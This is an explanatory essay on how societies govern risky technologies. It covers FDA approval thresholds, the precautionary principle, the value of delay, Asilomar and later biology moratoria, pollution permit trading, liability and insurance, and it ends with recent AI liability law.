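A drug trial usually has to keep the chance of passing a useless drug at or below 2.5%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the rate that would do the least expected harm for each disease. They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. If the FDA approves a drug that doesn't work, each patient suffers side effects, which they rated 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). If it rejects a drug that works, the harm to each patient equals the severity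 of the disease, which they estimated from American death and disability figures for 2010. They also counted the harm from longer trials, which expose more people to a bad drug or delay a good one. They then searched for the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
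| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer harms each patient about ten times as much as wrongly approving one, so the best rule is lenient. For prostate cancer, the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is too lenient. The best limit for HIV is close to the usual one because effective treatments existed by 2010, but the same method would surely have given a much higher figure in 1988. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

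These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one new drug in ten worked, a 27.9% pass rate for useless drugs would mean that about 70% of approved drugs were useless, and the method would produce a stricter rule. The 2015 calculation also makes leniency look better than it should, because it counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a good drug, as if the drug were a cure. The trials are designed to detect fairly small benefits. The ordering of the diseases is more believable than the exact rates.

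The method's main advantage is that it separates the value judgment from the statistics. A patient who fears side effects less than the authors do can enter a lower number and see how the answer changes. The FDA has moved slightly in this direction. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's 2026 draft guidance lets some trials depart from a fixed false-positive rate if the agency agrees and the company justifies the design in other ways.

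### Precaution and its critics

Outside medicine, arguments about the burden of proof usually concern the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, scientific uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, officials remain free to weigh the costs.

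The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, sets out a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and says that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. Taken literally, this forbids anything that might do harm until somebody shows that it won't. The European Union applies a milder version to genetically modified crops by requiring approval before sale.

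Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, but argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option. For example, it rules out approving a new drug that might injure people, but also rules out keeping the drug off the market, because patients might die without it. He thinks people miss this because they focus on some risks and overlook others, as when they fear nuclear reactors but forget about coal smoke.

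A defender can reply that the principle applies only to new activities, so it requires leaving things as they are. This avoids the contradiction, but the defender must then explain why the harms of existing arrangements should count for less. One reason is that people have had longer to discover the dangers of old technologies and adapt to them. That argument is reasonable for a new pesticide when the old one works well, but weak for a new pancreatic cancer drug, because existing treatments rarely cure the disease.

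In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that demanding proof of safety in advance amounts to demanding trial without error, and that people mostly learn what is dangerous by trying things. The same technology often both harms and protects people, so blocking it also blocks the protection. He thought a society that experiments widely becomes richer and better at recovering from surprises, which makes it safer than one that tries to predict every danger. He accepted prevention where officials can predict a danger well and know a safe remedy.

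Wildavsky's case for trial and error is strong when errors are small and people notice them quickly. Thalidomide's effects were so unusual that doctors identified the cause within a few years of its launch. American doctors began giving pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol in the 1940s, but it took until 1971 to discover that some of the women's daughters were developing a rare cancer. Like Lindblom's small steps, trial and error also can't undo irreversible harm, such as an engineered organism spreading through the wild and destroying a fishery.

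### What a year of waiting is worth

People who disagree about how bad an error would be can sometimes still agree to wait. Suppose a government is considering an irreversible release with a 60% chance of a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of a loss of 120. A year of research would reveal which outcome would occur, and the government would then go ahead only if it was the gain, which the delay would reduce to 90.

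People differ over how much weight, w, to give the harm. Someone with w = 1 counts a unit of harm the same as a unit of gain. Releasing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120w, or 60 − 48w. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 90, or 54, because the bad case then brings neither gain nor harm.

| Weight on harm (w) | Release now | Wait a year | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 54 | 0 |
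| 2 | −36 | 54 | 0 |

Waiting is better for everyone whose weight is above one-eighth. If the only choices were release and a ban, people with weights of 1 and 2 would disagree. When waiting is also possible, both prefer it, without having to settle whose weight is right. Kenneth Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher described this advantage of keeping options open in 1974. An ordinary cost-benefit test can miss this advantage, because at a weight of 1 immediate release passes with a gain of 12.

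The result reverses if delay does enough harm. Suppose the release is a treatment and most of the patients would die during the year of waiting, so that releasing it afterwards yields only 10 in the good case. Waiting is then worth 6, and anyone with a weight below 1.125 should release now. ACT UP's members were in roughly this position.

Waiting also loses its advantage if the government learns nothing from it. Releasing the technology after an uninformative year carries the same risk for a smaller benefit. It is worth 54 − 48w, which is always 6 less than releasing at once. People who give harm a weight above 1.25 would do better with a ban, and everyone else with immediate release. Someone who asks for a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn from it. Imperfect research can still be worth the delay. If it would detect the bad case only half the time, waiting is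 better than immediate release for weights above one-quarter.

The example assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities and agrees on what counts as a gain. It is of little use to people who think a technology is wrong even if it works, as many opponents of embryo research do.

### Approvals that officials can take back

A regulator may be able to learn whether a technology is dangerous without making everyone wait for it. Suppose officials could withdraw the technology after a year, when only a tenth of the harm had occurred, and that using it would reveal the danger as reliably as research. Immediate release would then be worth 60 − 4.8w, so anyone whose weight w is below 1.25 would prefer it to waiting.

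A staged licence limits harm by exposing only a few people at first. Drug trials already do this, growing from a few dozen people to several thousand. In the 1970s Senators Kennedy and Javits proposed adding a stage of "conditional release", in which only approved doctors could prescribe a new drug, and only for approved purposes. Seidman suspected that this would just shift the controversy to different decisions, since somebody would still have to weigh risks against benefits at each stage. He was probably right, but a wrong decision does less harm when fewer people are exposed. Thalidomide returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, under a scheme that required doctors to register and women to take pregnancy tests.

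Withdrawing an approval can be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The burden of proof, which had been on the company before approval, shifted to the FDA when it tried to remove the drug.

A sunset clause, which makes a permission expire on a set date, puts the burden of proof back on the company. In the European Union, a conditional licence for a medicine lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. If the promised evidence never arrives, officials can decline to renew the licence. That may be hard once patients depend on the drug, and a yearly renewal can become a formality.

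All of this depends on somebody noticing the harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors' reports can reveal an unusual injury, like the birth defects caused by thalidomide, but heart attacks are common, so doctors have little reason to suspect a painkiller. Detecting that kind of harm requires comparing large groups of people who take the drug with similar people who don't.

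Leaving most of the testing until after release also requires being able to take the product back. Pharmacies can return unsold pills, but nobody can recall an engineered insect that has bred in the wild or an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. For products like these, most of the testing has to come before release.

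## Can scientists set the limits themselves?

The scientists planning to make a dangerous organism are usually the first people who can foresee the danger. In June 1971 Bob Pollack, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Paul Berg at Stanford University. Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and Pollack feared it might cause cancer in people. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg at first dismissed the worry, but then talked to colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later.

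Researchers had learned to cut open a small ring of bacterial DNA, insert a gene from another species, and return the ring to a bacterium, which copied the gene whenever it divided. The result is called recombinant DNA, and soon many laboratories could make it. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the new gene usually adds less than a thousandth to the bacterium's own DNA. Nobody knew whether such a small addition could make a harmless microbe dangerous.

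### The pause and the conference

In 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger of recombinant DNA. The academy appointed a committee of eleven, led by Berg, which published its letter in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The committee admitted that it had little evidence of a hazard and that science might lose some worthwhile work. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, to set up an advisory committee.

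The letter had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause had to last only seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end it.

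They agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The summary by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, describes four levels:

| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no hazard | Ordinary hospital-laboratory hygiene |
| Low | A new organism that is unlikely to behave differently | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
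| Moderate | An organism that could well cause disease or ecological damage | Air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The main new idea was to breed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that a leak would do little harm. The participants agreed to defer a few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

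All the levels were provisional, and the precautions would start strict and change as people learned more. That made agreement easier, since a scientist who thought the danger imaginary could accept an air lock now if later evidence might allow its removal. Even so, the biologists Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, opposed issuing any declaration.

### How a promise became a condition of funding

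The NIH's new committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference. Its 14 members, all scientists, spent most of 1975 turning the conference's principles into rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, then insisted on a public hearing, which dismayed the committee's chairman.

Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Opponents in several towns were also threatening to ban the research. So the voluntary system, little more than a year old, was already weakening when the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

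The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to comply. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that, under the current version, an institution that takes federal money for any recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA research, including projects it pays for itself.

Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to isolate the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. That year members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the research. The NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages from the bills, including those setting out heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

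Meanwhile the evidence was becoming more reassuring. Experts at a 1977 workshop agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and again every few months after that. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that about 80% of studies used this strain, and that the NIH lowered the precautions for some of this work in 1980 and exempted the strain from the rules in 1981.

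In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-sponsored a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. By then the committee had 25 voting members, at least six of them chosen for their knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and public health. In February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The evidence seems to justify the committee's repeated loosening of the rules for research, though a committee made up largely of researchers deserves suspicion when it does this. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) counts hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. He was hardly neutral, but the record has not contradicted his claim.

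### What the organisers left out

From the start, Berg had wanted to limit the discussion to health hazards. When he described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight about the ethics of engineering human beings. According to one account, he hardly got a chance to speak.

At Asilomar the organisers controlled the agenda. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons, although he thought the technique might be the most powerful yet for making them. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that participants were split over whether limits on research violated a right to free inquiry. Berg offered a substitute sentence, that some experiments should not be done with the containment "available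 today". Nearly everybody accepted it because it left open what scientists might do later.

Leaving out weapons probably made little practical difference. Governments had already agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It came into force a month after the conference, and its members agreed in 1980 that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, had secretly begun using recombinant DNA for weapons before Asilomar, and a resolution by 150 biologists would probably not have stopped it.

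The ethical questions are harder to dismiss. Berg defends setting them aside by saying that altering human genes was still far off and that society could deal with it when the time came. But *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows from newspaper coverage of the time that many people already saw the research as a first step towards redesigning humans. In 2000 many of the conference's leaders returned to Asilomar with historians and ethicists. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), written by the reunion's organiser, reports a consensus that the original meeting had succeeded only because it kept to questions of safety.

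The scientists at the Asilomar conference could agree about air locks because nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. Their success may not carry over to disputes about whether research should happen at all, since an air lock does not address the objection that people should not redesign living things. Paul Berg, who helped organize the conference, wrote in 2004 that a similar conference on embryo research or inherited genetic changes would end in acrimony, and that such disputes might have to be settled by majority rule.

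So the exclusion made agreement possible and postponed the dispute. That was reasonable, because arguing about human nature in 1975 would have delayed the laboratory rules without settling anything. But the organisers gave nobody the job of returning to the question. The NIH committee turned to it only in 1983, when it agreed to help the NIH respond to *Splicing Life*, a report suggesting that the committee might review experiments that put new genes into patients. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that a working group then recommended that the committee take on this role. The committee, whose authority still came from American research funding, reviewed its first proposal in 1989.

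### Seven residents of Cambridge

Harvard University's plan for a special laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976. Mayor Al Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of it. In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The pause lasted about six months.

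The council also set up a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. They met twice a week for about four months and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They acted like a jury and listened to scientists on both sides (Cambridge Day, 2026). They unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions.

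The Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. Each institution's safety committee had to include a city-approved member from outside the institution. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments. If the NIH relaxed its rules, a local committee had to review the affected work. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and could be made to close their laboratories.

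The board took extra months to reach much the same answer as the scientists, but a council that had split 5 to 4 was now unanimous, and the rules covered companies that the NIH could not regulate. The rules did not drive the industry away, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge.

### Judges in their own case

Critics of Asilomar complained that scientists had judged their own case. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself, and nearly all had a professional interest in the outcome. Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed the research, sent a paper that most participants apparently read and threw away. Jonathan King, one of its members, thought sending a single critic to a meeting of 150 people would have been "a set-up".

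The scientists' defenders can reply that nobody else understood the danger in time. Scientists first reported recombinant DNA in 1972 and were publicly discussing its hazards the next year. Fredrickson admits that he had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA when he became head of the NIH in 1975, and a legislature would have needed even longer to understand the danger.

This is a good argument for letting scientists raise the alarm and call a pause, but a weaker one for letting them decide when to end it. By then others have had time to learn. Seven Cambridge residents learned enough in a few months, although they relied on rules that scientists had written. The molecular biologists knew how to make new bacteria, but they were not experts on the whole danger. Fredrickson regretted that they had not consulted specialists in infection, who would have told them that the laboratory strain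 was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

Ignorance therefore led the scientists to make the rules stricter than necessary, which is not what one would expect from people protecting their own interests. The next group's mistakes may not be as harmless.

### Pathogens that research makes more dangerous

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers paused experiments that might help bird flu spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year. The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, when the White House, after accidents at federal laboratories, stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop too, and the pause applied to foreign laboratories only if they took American money. The NIH exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause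 after the health department had set up a review of risky proposals.

No grant holder is known to have openly defied the pause, but there was a long dispute about what it covered. The NIH had allowed EcoHealth Alliance, an American research charity, to continue work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2021 the agency said the charity had failed to report some results promptly, which EcoHealth denied. In January 2025 the government barred it from federal funding for five years. Officials who enforce a limit through grants depend heavily on what grant holders tell them.

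A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay.

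The White House finally approved the replacement in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. A second category covers certain research abroad. Galen Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that officials will now judge a project by its possible consequences instead of checking it against a short list of pathogens. This should catch dangers nobody thought to list, but it also gives researchers and officials more to disagree about.

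According to the policy, nobody should do the most dangerous research anywhere, in any circumstances. A funding ban cannot achieve that by itself, because laboratories that don't seek American money can ignore it.

### Edited babies

Berg and Baltimore tried the Asilomar approach again in April 2015. With Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and others, they asked scientists to hold off using CRISPR to make inherited changes in people. The NIH refused to fund any editing of human embryos, and its director said that people almost universally saw inherited changes as a line that should not be crossed. Camporesi and Cavaliere (2016) show in *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* that opinion was more divided. Some British philosophers thought research on edited embryos was a moral duty, though that did not mean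 they wanted edited babies yet.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried little penalty. Investigators said that He had raised his own money and avoided supervision. Several American scientists had known of his plans and did not stop him. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime, and it was already a crime in Britain.

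In March 2019 Berg and 17 others called in *Nature* for governments to allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They appealed to governments because He Jiankui had shown that an appeal to scientists could not stop one who was determined to go ahead. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Neither call has legal force. Since 2015 the US Congress has blocked regulators from considering applications, through a spending clause that it has to renew every year. The research can still get private money, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for it.

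### Mirror life

Proteins and DNA can each be left-handed or right-handed, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of each. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium from the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a "mirror" bacterium, which could then spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it. Some of the 38, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells.

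The signatories could not force anyone to comply. The limit depends on funders refusing grants and on the opinion of scientists in a small field, and nobody appears to have openly defied it. Giving up the goal of making a mirror bacterium required little sacrifice, since it was probably at least ten years away and the group wanted research on simpler mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, to continue.

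Scientists discussed the warning at an anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025, and at later meetings in Paris and Manchester they considered which research should be off limits. That question is harder, because some work on mirror molecules is also a step toward making a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes such molecules, argued in *Nature* against stopping his field over an organism that may be a long way off. As of early December 2026, no country appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror bacteria.

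### When restraint held

Scientists kept their promises most reliably when they lost little by waiting. The 1974 pause lasted only months, and mirror bacteria are still years away. The San Francisco team broke the rules while racing its rivals, and He Jiankui stood to gain fame by being first.

It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and that most relied on public money. In 1974 the people who could make recombinant DNA largely knew one another, and the NIH could make their promise a condition of funding. By 2016 laboratories worldwide were using CRISPR, which could cost as little as $30. Pathogen research still depends mostly on grants, which is why the American government could stop some of it.

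Fear of legislation seems to have done more to keep scientists following the rules than to start the pause, since the bills came in 1977, after the pause had begun. By then scientists had good reason to prefer the NIH's guidelines to anything Congress might write. The mirror life signatories needed no such threat because they feared the organism itself.

These conditions can disappear as a technique spreads and companies begin to profit from it. This happened with recombinant DNA, but by then the evidence suggested that most of the experiments were safe, so nobody learned whether scientists would have kept holding back if the danger had been real.

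## Can prices, liability and insurance replace agreement?

Promises of restraint weaken when companies start to profit from a technique. Governments can respond by making harm expensive for companies, so that the profit motive gives them a reason to be careful. Some economists go further and argue that prices let people cooperate without sharing any goals. If they are right, a divided society that relied on prices would need to agree on less.

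The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version of this argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin. They don't need to know why tin is scarce or agree on who deserves it. Hayek later argued that markets let people with different aims benefit from one another's efforts.

The argument works best when everyone affected takes part in the trade. The Kashiwazaki resident has no say when TEPCO sells power to Tokyo. Tradable permits, liability and insurance are meant to make prices reflect interests like hers, but somebody must first decide what counts as harm and who owes what to whom.

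### Trading the right to pollute

In the 1970s, American power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys to meet limits on local air pollution. The chimneys carried sulphur dioxide from burning coal high into the air, and it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how Congress responded in 1990 with a market in permits.

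Congress wanted to cut yearly emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 the programme covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 it capped the combined emissions of about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave power companies free allowances, each good for one ton. Companies that wanted to emit more than their allowances covered had to buy more, and those with spare allowances could sell or save them. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and the fine was $2,000 for each excess ton.

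Suppose plant A can cut its sulphur emissions for $100 a ton and plant B for $500. A rule requiring each plant to cut 1,000 tons costs them $600,000 in total. Under trading, B can buy 1,000 allowances from A for $300 each, and A then cuts 2,000 tons for $200,000. Total emissions are the same, and each company is $200,000 better off than under the rule. Congress sets the total, and trading determines which plants make the cuts. This can work without officials knowing each plant's costs or companies caring about lakes.

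Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Estimates of how much money trading saved range from 15% to 90%, depending on the years studied and the conventional rule used for comparison. About a third of the early reductions came from railway deregulation rather than trading, because deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. But a rule requiring every plant to install cleaning equipment might have stopped companies from taking advantage of that coal.

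Congress, not the market, set the cap. It had no credible estimate of what different caps would be worth, so it aimed for roughly the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. The cuts also had to be large enough to satisfy environmental groups and meet a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. People could therefore accept the cap for different reasons, much as Sunstein describes. Legislators could also use free allowances to win support without changing the total amount of pollution. The law passed the Senate by 89 to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

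The cap was probably too high. Later studies estimated the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at $2 billion or less. More than 95% of the benefit came from improved human health, mostly fewer deaths from fine particles. Hardly anyone had expected this in 1990. The estimate depends on the value assigned to a statistical life, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if that value were a tenth as high.

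The law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to tighten the cap when this evidence emerged. The agency tried through a separate rule in 2005, but some states and power companies sued, and a court struck the rule down in July 2008. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. By 2012, after a replacement rule had restricted trading between states, an allowance cost 56 cents. Political support for permit trading had gone as well. A 2009 bill to trade carbon permits passed the House by only 219 to 212, with 4% of Republicans in favor, and died in the Senate.

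With permit trading, Congress did not have to agree on how each plant should cut its pollution. Congress still had to agree on how much pollution to allow, and it could not agree on a new limit when the facts changed.

### A firm that cannot pay

Liability doesn't require anyone to set a total. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains how it leads companies to take care. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident that does harm h is p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of precautions plus expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h. Minimizing that cost therefore leads it to choose the level of care that is best for society.

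Liability fails when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm, and spending $200 million on precautions would cut the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No extra care | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million |
| Extra care | $200 million + 0.5% × $100 billion = $700 million | $200 million + 0.5% × $10 billion = $250 million |

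The precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the firm only $50 million, so the firm won't buy it. The firm would need more than $40 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth buying. The firm may also take on projects it should leave alone. A project that earns $300 million looks profitable to a firm facing an expected loss of $100 million, even though it costs society at least $700 million.

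*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that a negligence rule reduces this problem, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. The firm in the example would then weigh the $200 million cost of care against a 1% chance of losing everything, so it would take care if it had more than $20 billion. With $10 billion, it still wouldn't. Negligence also requires a court to decide how much care is proper, and victims of a careful firm get no compensation.

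Courts can correct for some other weaknesses of liability. If only one polluter in four has to pay, quadrupling the damages restores the incentive to prevent harm. But higher damages make no difference to a firm that would already lose everything it owns. Lawsuits also cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a rare catastrophe, the injurer's inability to pay seems decisive and is a strong reason to set safety rules in advance.

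Under a liability system, people don't have to agree on how to make a factory safe, but judges and legislators still have to decide which losses count. A court can put a price on a ruined house fairly easily but has much more trouble pricing the loss of a village. An opponent of embryo research can't claim damages for an embryo that the law doesn't treat as a person.

### What an insurer can see

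Insurance can restore the incentive to take care. Suppose the law made the same firm buy cover for the full $100 billion. A fair premium would be $1 billion without the extra care and $500 million with it, so the firm would spend $200 million on care. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying mostly for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he couldn't have paid.

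An insurance premium affects how much care a customer takes only if the insurer can observe that care. An insurer can inspect a safety valve and charge less for a plant that has one. It can also exclude some causes of loss, or refuse to pay if the customer has ignored its conditions. But if it can't tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, it can't charge less for better training. The insured utility then has less reason to train them well, a problem economists call moral hazard.

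The evidence on whether insurers reduce risk is mixed. When Michigan closed a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, owners had to turn to private insurance, which cost more for leak-prone tanks. Leaks then fell by more than 20%, according to a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider car insurance coverage in the United States had led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who insure company directors against lawsuits and reported in 2010 that these insurers did little to monitor how companies were run. Insurers seem to help most where accidents are common enough to price and precautions are easy to check, and neither is true of a disaster that has never happened.

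### Ninety-five reactors in one pool

In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might cause, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits what they can owe the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these amounts for 2025:

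| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers | Up to $7.9 million per reactor |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

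The fund for compensating victims of nuclear accidents under the US Price-Anderson Act comes to a little over $16 billion. An average reactor site pays about $1.5 million a year for the first layer of insurance. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a household near a reactor can't insure its home against one. Congress has extended the Act to 2065.

The Act worked well at Three Mile Island, where insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, with the last case ending in 2003. The Fukushima clean-up, by contrast, is estimated to cost 22 trillion yen. That is well over $100 billion, many times the American fund, though part of it is for work on the site itself, which American owners insure separately.

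The second layer does little to reward safe operators, because it is charged equally to all large power reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After an accident that did $10 billion of damage, the first layer would cover $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would owe no more per reactor than any other. Companies still have a strong reason to be careful, since an accident would lose them their own plant, and some reason to worry about each other's standards. But sharing the bill equally removes most of the incentive that liability is supposed to provide, so regulators have to supply it.

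When Congress capped liability under the Price-Anderson Act, it also made a value judgment about how much of the loss from a catastrophe victims should risk bearing so that the country could have reactors. People living near two planned plants, in North and South Carolina, challenged the cap, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, leaving the choice to Congress. The Act helped carry out a decision to have nuclear power and could not have replaced that decision.

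### AI companies and their insurers

Lawmakers are still deciding how liability applies to AI. European Union member states must apply a new product liability law to goods sold after 9 December 2026. The law treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person needs to show a defect but not carelessness. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

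The United States has relied mostly on state law and ordinary lawsuits. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the case. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI liability law.

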